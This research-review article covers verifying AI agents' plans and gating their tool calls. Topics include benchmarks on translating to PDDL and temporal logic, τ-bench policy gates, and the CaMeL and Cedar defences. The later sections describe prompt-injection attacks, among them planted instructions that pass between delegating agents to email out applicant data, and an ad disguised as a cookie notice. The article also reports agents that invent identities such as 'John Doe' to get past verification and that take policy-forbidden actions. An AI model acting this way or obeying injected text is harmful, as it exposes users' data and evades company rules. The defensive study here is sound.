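In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues call specification the whole field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of AI translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct, meaning they described the problem the user had in mind. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal.

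The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, first released in July 2024). GPT-4o translated 24.8% of the descriptions correctly without examples or extra training. Google's Gemma 2 27B translated 34.2% correctly after training on the task. A program compared each translation with a reference answer by turning both into graphs and testing whether the graphs had the same structure. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were readable PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. So for about 70% of the descriptions, a planner could have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem.

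These numbers probably overstate the danger. The benchmark covers three simple domains, two of which do not sort objects into types. The AI models kept adding types anyway, apparently because they had seen other versions of these domains in training. This mistake is less worrying than a wrong goal, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored it.

Dantas and colleagues rate their evidence on GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. They rate the PDDL figure Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce a substantially different number. They marked it down because it comes from a single benchmark in a narrow setting and because the study had limitations. Seven of the review's nine main claims have the same rating, including its finding that blocking unsafe actions seldom leads to safely completed tasks, and none is rated High. The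 review itself also has weaknesses, since one person selected the studies and a later check found eleven relevant papers that the review had missed.

A newer study, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), found much higher accuracy. Six AI models from 2025 correctly handled 92% to 96% of 90 goals for testing video games. The task was easier, because the researchers supplied the domain and the list of objects and asked only for the goal. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and the correct response was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 goals. The models made many more such errors before the researchers added examples to the prompt showing why a goal might be impossible to express.

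Results for temporal logic vary just as widely. Dantas and colleagues cite semantic accuracy between 44.4% and 86.11%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguous wording. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised translator got the syntax right 93.7% of the time but the meaning right only 27.8% of the time. General AI models from 2024 did worse. Automatic tests caught few of the errors. About 86% of the translator's formulas passed tests for being well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but most of those had the wrong meaning.

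Error rates vary, but the kinds of error are fairly consistent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts 137 errors in formulas that its evaluators had marked as wrong, and only 2 were syntax errors. In 32 cases part of the requirement was missing, in 29 a basic statement was badly defined, and in 18 an expected temporal operator was absent. In 23 cases the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. These last errors are the most dangerous for a gate because they cause false acceptances, as in the backup example.

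Small words cause some of the trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tested 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a case in which GPT-4o translated "unless" as a simple "not", although the engineers meant "until a condition occurs". Swapping "until" and "eventually" may be the easiest of these errors to fix. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) found such swaps to be rare in AI models with extra training on the task. Their remaining errors mostly involved sentences that a human reader could also take in two ways. (Computer-checked mathematics has a similar problem when someone misstates a theorem.)

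### Checking the translation

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into ordinary language. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), an AI judge compares the back-translation with the original request and scores its logic, order and time limits. If the score is too low, the system withholds the formula. One formula came back as a claim that one condition always implies another from 3 to 12 time units ahead. It scored 40 out of 100 on time limits, so the system withheld it. This method catches many errors, but it again relies on an AI model's judgement, so it isn't guaranteed to be sound.

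*As You Wish*, by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, uses example runs to check whether a logic formula matches the user's request. The user describes in English what a farm robot should do. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission, and another writes a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) for the same request. The two instances compare only the number of tasks they found, because sharing more made them repeat each other's mistakes. A program then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 decides whether they match the request. If GPT-5 approves, the model checker SPIN checks the mission against the formula.

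A sample run is easier to judge than a formula. For the backup rule, a run with the deletion before the verification would expose the mistranslation. However, the program generates only some of the possible runs and might not include that one.

The researchers tried 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Most failures involved vague instructions, such as a request for samples from the north, centre and east of an orchard. All 20 attempts at missions suggested by farmers succeeded.

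One of those farmers asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The AI models had the field's dimensions, but the robot would have driven out of the field, possibly into danger. Zuzuárregui and Carpin count a mission to plant 300 feet of long beans, apparently the same one, as a success in all five attempts. The mission matched the formula, which matched the request, but no rule required the robot to stay inside the field. They conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

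### Longer plans

Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. Longer plans are usually harder to check because they involve more facts, each of which can double the number of states, and more decisions. A plan with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible paths. Length alone adds few states, since a fixed sequence of 300 actions from a known starting point passes through only 301. The time needed can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula being checked.

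Verification is faster when it covers less detail. AgentProof, a tool covered in the review, checks only the graph of steps in an agent's workflow and ignores most of the data. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

Another approach is to verify short plans separately and then join them. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) have an AI model write robot plans as programs. A fixed algorithm converts each program into a formal model, and the robot's designers supply the safety rules, so the check doesn't rely on an AI translation. The formal model allows any combination of sensor readings at every step. Ten yes-or-no sensors have 1,024 combinations and about a million possible changes between them, so it would be useful to avoid repeating the check for every long mission.

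Yang and colleagues prove that if two plans each satisfy a safety rule, and moving from the first plan to the start of the second cannot break the rule, then the combined plan satisfies it too. Any violation would have to occur in the first plan, at the join or in the second plan, and their proof rules out each in turn. The same argument extends to any number of plans.

The proof works for rules that depend only on the current state or on two neighbouring states, such as "never move while a person is in the way". It fails for some rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "never delete records from a table after placing it under a legal hold". Suppose one plan places a table under a hold and deletes nothing, while a second plan deletes old records from the same table and never places a hold. Each plan satisfies the rule on its own, and joining them breaks no rule at the point where the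 second plan starts, because it hasn't deleted anything yet. But running the first plan and then the second deletes records that are under a hold.

The designers can prevent this by letting the agent read whether a hold is in place and writing the rule in terms of that reading. The check of the second plan must then include the case where a hold already exists, and it rejects the plan unless the plan tests for a hold before deleting.

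## Customer-service agents whose actions are checked before they run

A plan that checks for a legal hold before deleting a record depends on data it finds when it runs. Many company rules also depend on such data. For example, whether an airline may cancel a booking depends on the details of that booking. A gate just before each action can look up the relevant record and stop the action if it breaks a rule. Researchers have often tested such gates on simulated customer-service desks.

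The usual tests are τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, both from the software company Sierra. One AI model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent receives a written company policy, talks to the customer, and uses tools that read or change a database. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and τ²-bench adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone setting. A program grades each run mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one.

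### Forbidden actions that raise no error

The airline's policy allows or forbids a cancellation based on the fare, the time since booking, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The cancellation tool checks none of these conditions. Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket says they booked it 10 hours ago, within the 24-hour limit for cancelling, but the record shows an earlier date. If the agent accepts this claim and sends a well-formed request, the tool cancels the booking without an error.

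The airline's policy document warns twice about this gap, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found another unenforced condition in a telecom tool that tops up a customer's data. The retail tools are stricter. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error to the agent and leaves the database unchanged.

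### Four read-only gates

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how often these silent errors happen. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost AI model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, and 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. It succeeded all five times on only 8% of the tasks. Running a task again doesn't help the airline much, because the record of a run doesn't show whether it went wrong.

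The researchers then placed four small programs, called gates, between the agent and its tools. Each gate receives the proposed tool call and the current database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". If a gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason. One gate looks up the booking before a cancellation and applies the policy's conditions to it. The other three reject baggage changes that break the allowance rules, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. The gates cannot write to the database, and they don't use an AI model or the answer key.

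The specification here is a condition written in Python, and the trusted base includes the gate's code and the accuracy of the database. Nobody proved that the code matches the policy, although some rule languages allow such proofs. The gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead. This means they are not strictly sound checks, even if every rule is right.

| Runs | Successful without gates | Successful with gates |
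|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, airline | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, airline, repeated with new random seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) |
| Retail, eight tasks | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 37 of 64 (57.8%) |

Most of the gain in the first row came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of all tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. In retail, the gates mostly duplicated checks that the tools already made, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests.

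The gates also varied in accuracy. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, none of which appear in the reference solutions, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were correct. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement. However, removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. Differences this small could be noise, so it isn't clear how much each gate contributed.

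A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that more customers got what they were entitled to. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the right response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse. An agent that refused every request might therefore score up to 48%, which is more than GPT-4o-mini scored with gates.

A later experiment gives some idea of whether gates work just by making agents do less. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used an AI model to turn the written policy into gates. With the gates, violations among an agent's changes to the airline database fell from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116. That leaves 119 permitted changes without the gates and 113 with them, so nearly all of the reduction was in violations. With a different AI model, Llama-3.3-70B, however, permitted changes fell by more than half, from 54 to 26.

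Yu and colleagues also found that rules extracted by an AI model are unsafe to enforce without checking them first. One draft rule, based on the policy "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool, including the two lookups that authenticate the user. Automatic checks repaired or discarded 37% of the draft airline rules for faults like this.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, asked whether stopping forbidden actions leads agents to finish their tasks within the rules. They compared three designs on τ-bench, with three runs of each task:

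- *Tool-Calling*: an AI model proposes a tool call and the call runs immediately.
- *Triad*: the same AI model plans the next step, writes the call, and then verifies it before it runs. The verifier applies general standards, such as confirming the customer's identity first.
- *Triad-Safety*: this works like Triad, except that the verifier's instructions also contain rules from the company policy.

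After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the last one runs anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. The study used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier is the same model as the agent, so the two are likely to share blind spots.

The *overall success rate* is the share of tasks that end with the correct database. The *safe success rate* is the share that do so without any rule violation, and the *unsafe success rate* is the difference between the two. For example, cancelling the right order without first verifying the customer's identity counts as an unsafe success. Sah and colleagues counted three kinds of violation: acting before verifying identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and using invented data.

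| Safe / unsafe success rate (%) | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.7 / 24.7 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 20.0 | 0.6 / 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.7 / 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 / 2.3 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 2.6 |

In the best-known result, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail, while safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was just as rare without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B it rose slightly with one, so the low rates don't show that blocking ruined tasks that would otherwise have gone well. The clearest drawback was added computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that an AI model processes).

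More surprisingly, unsafe successes in retail hardly fell, going from 21.2% to 20.9%. A verifier that stopped 94% of violations should have prevented most of them.

The two figures probably count different violations. GPT-OSS-20B used invented data in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this as identification. The verifier's instructions require it to approve any search for a customer's identity, because otherwise the agent could never identify anyone. This means it must also approve what seems to be the most common violation.

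If the rate of invented data was similar in all three designs, about 320 of the 345 retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B and Triad-Safety contained such a violation. If these were simply the 6% that the verifier missed, it would have blocked more than 5,000 others. The verifiers rejected calls only about 2,400 times in the whole study, which also suggests that the 6% figure doesn't account for these violations.

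Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes after an action is blocked, though they note that it comes from a single study. An identity search that the verifier had to approve seems to explain the retail figures better.

### A hundred tasks

Safe success can be low even with a verifier that catches every kind of violation equally well. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It tries something forbidden in 80 of them, and 30% of those would still end with the correct database if nothing stopped it. It tries nothing forbidden in the other 20 but completes only one. When blocked, it finds a permitted way to finish the task 5% of the time.

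| Forbidden actions blocked | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| 40 of 80 | 3 | 12 | 85 |
| 76 of 80 | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| 76 of 80, but the agent recovers half the time | 39 | 1 | 60 |

Blocking 95% of forbidden actions instead of none adds only four safe successes, because 72 of the 76 blocked tasks end in failure. Safe success improves a lot only when the agent gets better at recovering after a block. A company that tracks only overall success would see a drop from 25% to 6%, but forbidden actions also fall from 80 to 4, and an airline issuing refunds may well prefer that result.

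### What an agent needs after a rejection

An agent that learns only that its call was rejected still has to work out what to do instead. In one airline task, a customer with a basic-economy ticket wanted different flights. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* correctly blocked the change, because the policy doesn't allow it for basic economy. The reference solution upgrades the cabin first and then changes the flights.

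Agents often fail to recover from a rejection. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five runs. When agents in the Verifier Tax study used up their three attempts, the verifier had rejected all three for the same reason. The study's recovery rates are uncertain because they come from few cases. After a safety rejection, GPT-OSS-20B went on to succeed in 32% of 25 airline cases and none of the three retail cases.

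Kang and colleagues tested larger AI models and two kinds of check. ToolGuard is fixed program code that checks each call without access to the conversation. PolicyGuard is a second AI model that has access to the conversation and sends the agent feedback on which step is missing, such as asking the customer to confirm. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, both checks raised the share of tasks requiring a refusal that the agent got right in all four trials from 96% to 100%. On tasks that required a permitted change, ToolGuard cut this share from 50% to 19%, while PolicyGuard raised it to 58%.

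Part of the difference comes from better feedback, and part comes from PolicyGuard having more information. The same booking request can be correct or wrong depending on whether the customer has just agreed to it, so a check that uses only the request must get one of these cases wrong. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or on earlier lookups. When they hid the conversation from an AI verifier, none of the 104 runs that required a permitted change succeeded.

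Useful feedback would include which rule the agent broke, which record triggered the rule and what the agent can still do. The gate in *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first two and distinguishes calls the agent should revise from requests it should refuse. The system described by He and colleagues shows the agent the remaining steps of its verified plan after a block.

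Replanning would have to search for a sequence of permitted actions that starts from the current database and meets the customer's request, or establish that none exists. The timing of a rejection also matters, because an agent could cancel a customer's old booking before a gate rejects the new one, leaving the customer without a flight. Checking the whole plan before running any of it would avoid this.

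### Longer tasks

Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step an agent takes is correct and within the rules 98% of the time. The agent would safely complete a 10-step task about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. If a gate catches the mistakes and the agent recovers from half of them, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and the agent completes the 50-step task about 61% of the time.

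Allowing more conversation turns helped only some agents. GLM-4-9B's overall success on airline tasks rose from 14.7% after 10 turns to 28.7% after 30. GPT-OSS-20B had stopped improving by turn 15, and in a separate retail test, raising its limit from 30 turns to as many as 80 made no difference. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Longer tasks create more chances for both, but the difference in success may simply be because harder tasks cause more errors and more failures.

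Long procedures can also contain mistakes that a gate on database changes cannot catch. In telecom support, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and confirm that the phone works, without changing the company's records. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned each policy into a graph of steps and used a second AI model to tell the agent, at each customer turn, which step came next. GPT-5.4 passed all four trials on 19% of telecom tasks without help, 20% with PolicyGuard and 61% with PolicyGuide. On airline tasks, where few rules prescribe an order, PolicyGuide was only 4 points better than PolicyGuard. It is also less strict than a true gate, because an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

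### Errors in the benchmark

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of benchmarks, and some of its answer keys are wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. One airline answer key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that follows the policy fails this task. A cleaned-up version described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

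These errors can't explain why safe success on the retail tasks was close to zero, but they make differences of a few points on the airline tasks hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of airline tasks, and Sierra has since fixed many more in a newer version. The lack of other benchmarks is harder to fix. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark in which agents are tempted to break rules that the tools don't enforce, but found none that met their criteria.

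The Verifier Tax results may also provide little evidence about stronger AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four trials on 72% of the τ²-bench airline tasks without an external check, while the two small AI models reached the correct database state in less than 30% of runs.

### Steps that change data

Cuadron and colleagues provide the best evidence on where to put the strictest checks. Only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps changed data, but these steps accounted for most of the difference between success and failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing data-changing step cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. If a task has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1), one data-changing mistake lowers the chance to about 14%, while one lookup mistake lowers it to about 76%.

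The gap comes partly from how τ-bench grades tasks. An extra refund changes the final database and an extra lookup doesn't, so the refund almost certainly counts as a failure. But a real company would also care much more about the extra refund.

Before each step that changes data, SABER reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the customer to confirm. On a corrected set of airline tasks, the AI model Qwen3-Thinking succeeded 58% of the time without these measures, 68% with reminders, 69% with confirmations and 79% with both. On retail tasks, either measure alone raised success from 67% to about 81%, but both together raised it only to 78%. Confirmations interrupt roughly one turn in six, so they are much less tiresome than approving every step.

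A customer who wants a refund that the policy forbids will still confirm the request, so confirmation shows only that the agent understood it. The company still needs a gate that checks the action against the policy.

Lookups need some checking too. The search for "John Doe" changed no data, but it gave the agent access to an account without identifying the customer. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that an earlier tool call did not return. Taken literally, this rule would reject even the name and postcode an honest customer provides, so the program would also have to accept details from the customer's messages.

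## Agents bound by rules enforced outside the AI model

Catching an invented name like "John Doe" requires a record of where each value came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that keeps this record for every value in an agent's plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Cedar, a permission language from Amazon, checks each request against written rules that a solver can analyse in advance. Neither design relies on the AI model to behave well, because ordinary software decides which tool calls run.

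### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user writes, "Bob has emailed me his new address. Send him the sales report." An ordinary agent reads Bob's email and then decides what to do next, so instructions hidden in the email can influence the decision. CaMeL uses one AI model to read the email and another to decide what to do.

The *privileged model* sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes the whole plan in advance, in a restricted form of Python:

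```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's new address", email)
report  = get_file("sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs these lines in order. It fetches the email and stores it with tags for its source and permitted readers. The *quarantined model* then reads the email. It has no tools, so it can only return a value, in this case an address, which the interpreter tags as coming from the email. The report gets its own tags, which might list Bob and the rest of the sales team as permitted readers. Before the last line runs, a short Python function called a policy checks the proposed call and all its tags, then allows or denies the call.

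An attacker who wrote the email could include an instruction to forward every invoice to eve@example.com. This might fool the quarantined model, but the privileged model never sees the instruction, and no line of the program forwards invoices. The attacker could also give Eve's address as Bob's. The program would then run as planned and try to send Eve the report, but the policy would block the message because Eve is not one of the report's permitted readers.

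The same policy would stop a legitimate email if Bob's new address were not on the list yet. The tags record where an address came from, not whose it is. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a plan finds Bob's address in a channel's messages and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". A rule that direct messages may go only to trusted recipients rejects this plan, though the plan may be harmless. The user could get around the rule by typing the address into the request, because CaMeL trusts values that come from the user.

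### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of that program runs, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that no tool call runs if the policy denies it. Both guarantees hold even if an attacker completely controls what the quarantined model returns.

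The trusted base includes the interpreter, the policies, the tags, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the outputs of some tools and the user's request. The argument for the guarantees is informal, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers listed this as a limitation.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office files, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that attackers pursue through text in tool results. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, adapted it for teams of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each AI model in each setup and used no policies, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from reading.

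| AI model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on this benchmark without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its security there. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on that result, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in a large test. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which a benchmark can't measure.

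CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest AI models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output.

On the original AgentDojo without attacks, four of the five undefended AI models completed between 73% and 89% of the tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same tasks through CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller AI model, and 49 of 97 succeeded. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the other 48, although no attacker was involved. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. These studies used different setups,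 so comparing their figures with those for undefended agents gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

### Where the separation weakens

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the table all exploited the same weakness, which arises when one agent gives instructions to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent then sent the summary in a message to a third agent, which handled notifications. Each agent followed its own program correctly, but the third treated this message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker.

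Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a system has at least two such agents that can freely pass results to one another, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. They solve this by sending instructions and data separately and having an interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but it lowered success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

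For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the screen might show. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading AI models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement without leaving its plan. A policy can't easily prevent this, because "click at this point" has no clear meaning, unlike "send this file to this person".

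This may also explain why a CaMeL-style control for agents that run shell commands did not measurably reduce successful attacks in *INFUSE* (2026). One shell command can do almost anything, so fixing the order of the commands restricts very little. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

### What is proved about Cedar

Cedar lets a company write its permission rules separately from its application code. Each request identifies who is asking, the action, the resource and details such as an amount. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

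*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) models the language formally in Lean and proves that it has these properties. It also proves that a rule that passes Cedar's validator will not cause certain errors, such as reading a field that doesn't exist. Working through the proofs exposed several bugs.

Companies run a separate version of Cedar written in the programming language Rust. Cutler and colleagues compare it with the Lean version on large numbers of random inputs, which has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. They have not proved that the two versions always agree, so the Rust code is part of the trusted base.

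The validator matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). If Cedar ignores a forbid rule, the action that rule should have stopped may go ahead, much as the customer-service gates let a call through when they crashed.

### How a solver covers every request

Consider a rule that permits refunds of up to 500. A company might want to know whether its rules could ever allow a larger one. Cedar's compiler turns the question into a formula, which for this single rule is roughly:

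amount ≤ 500 and amount > 500

A solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true. No amount can satisfy both conditions, so the rule never allows a refund above 500. Cedar's 64-bit whole numbers allow about 18 quintillion possible amounts, but the solver doesn't have to try them one by one. If another rule let managers issue any refund, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a manager refunding 501.

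The answer is reliable only if the translation into a formula is correct. Cutler and colleagues first proved on paper that the translation is sound and complete, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that it has since proved this in Lean. Cedar avoids the limits that Rice's theorem places on programs in general because it has no general loops and its rules cannot change stored data. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

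The analysis is especially useful when someone edits a rule. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount for orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited editions. An editor changes the exception to "limited editions and more than 200 items". This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new rules are more permissive.

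### Cedar as a gate for AI agents

In March 2026 AWS made Cedar rules generally available as a control on AI agents, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks all calls that pass through it and blocks any that no rule permits. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would never let the agent use. Some facts used in a decision, such as whether a customer has platinum status, come from the user's login credentials, so the AI model cannot invent them. The model does choose the refund amount, so the rule has to limit it.

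Administrators can describe a rule in English and have an AI model translate it into Cedar. Automatic checks then look for mistakes such as a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, which could never permit anything. As with translations into temporal logic, these checks cannot catch every mistranslation. If the administrator meant 500 and the AI model wrote 5,000, the rule would still be consistent. AWS says the checks significantly improve accuracy, but gives no figures.

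### Two refunds of 400

Suppose the company intended 500 to be the limit for each order, and an agent refunds 400 on the same order twice. Cedar permits both requests, and the customer receives 800. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that no single request exceeds 500. To enforce the limit it intended, the company needed a rule about the sequence of requests on an order.

A gate for the whole sequence has to track the total already refunded on each order, T, which starts at 0. The gate permits a refund of amount a only if a is positive and T + a ≤ 500, and then adds a to T.

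| Refund requested | Rule for one request | T before | T + a | Rule for the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | permits | 0 | 400 | permits |
| 400 | permits | 400 | 800 | rejects |
| 100 | permits | 400 | 500 | permits |

T starts below the limit, and every refund the gate permits leaves it at or below 500, which proves that T can never exceed the limit. Each amount must be positive because otherwise, after a refund of 400, a "refund" of −400 would bring T back to 0 and allow another 400. The gate needs to store only one number per order to enforce this rule. A limit of 500 in any 30 days would require it to store the date and amount of each recent refund.

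AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that standard Cedar rules consider only the current request. A company could store T with the order and include it in each request. Cedar can add and compare numbers, so the solver could then prove that no permitted refund takes the total above 500, whatever the value of T. But the company would have to trust its own software to keep T accurate.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an AWS language whose rules can count or add up an agent's earlier calls. Timing is a difficulty, because an agent can make several calls at once. In AWS's example, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously under a limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third. With the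 safer rule, though, a transfer that the gate authorises but the bank then rejects still uses up part of the limit.

The memory of Dogwood's rules on AWS's platform covers only the current session and at most the past 24 hours. Two refunds of 400 would pass if they were in different sessions, and whoever calls the gateway chooses when to start a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit of this kind is therefore not a security control against a determined caller.

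Cedar's analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's conditions about past events, so a company that adopts the sequence rule gets a more suitable limit but loses the automatic proof about every request. AWS says this loss is why it made Dogwood a separate language.

Another option is to check the whole plan before it starts. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts CaMeL's program into a formal model and uses a model checker to test rules about sequences of steps, such as "get approval before isolating a computer from the network". It caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules in this test because CaMeL cannot express them. CaMeLoT's formal model leaves out values such as amounts, so it could forbid a second refund but could not calculate that two refunds of 400 total 800.

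### Requests, plans and content that the rules allow

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if an employee asks for a 400 refund on a friend's fake order, it produces a plan that issues the refund. Cedar permits the refund if the employee is allowed to make refunds of that size. A rule can limit how much the employee takes, but it can't block the refund because the order is fake unless some record shows that it is.

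Honest requests can also lead to bad plans. In the AgentDojo runs by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 plans passed the security checks of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but did not do what the user had asked. Stronger AI models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the policy would still allow a plan that attaches last year's sales report instead of this year's if the same people may read both reports.

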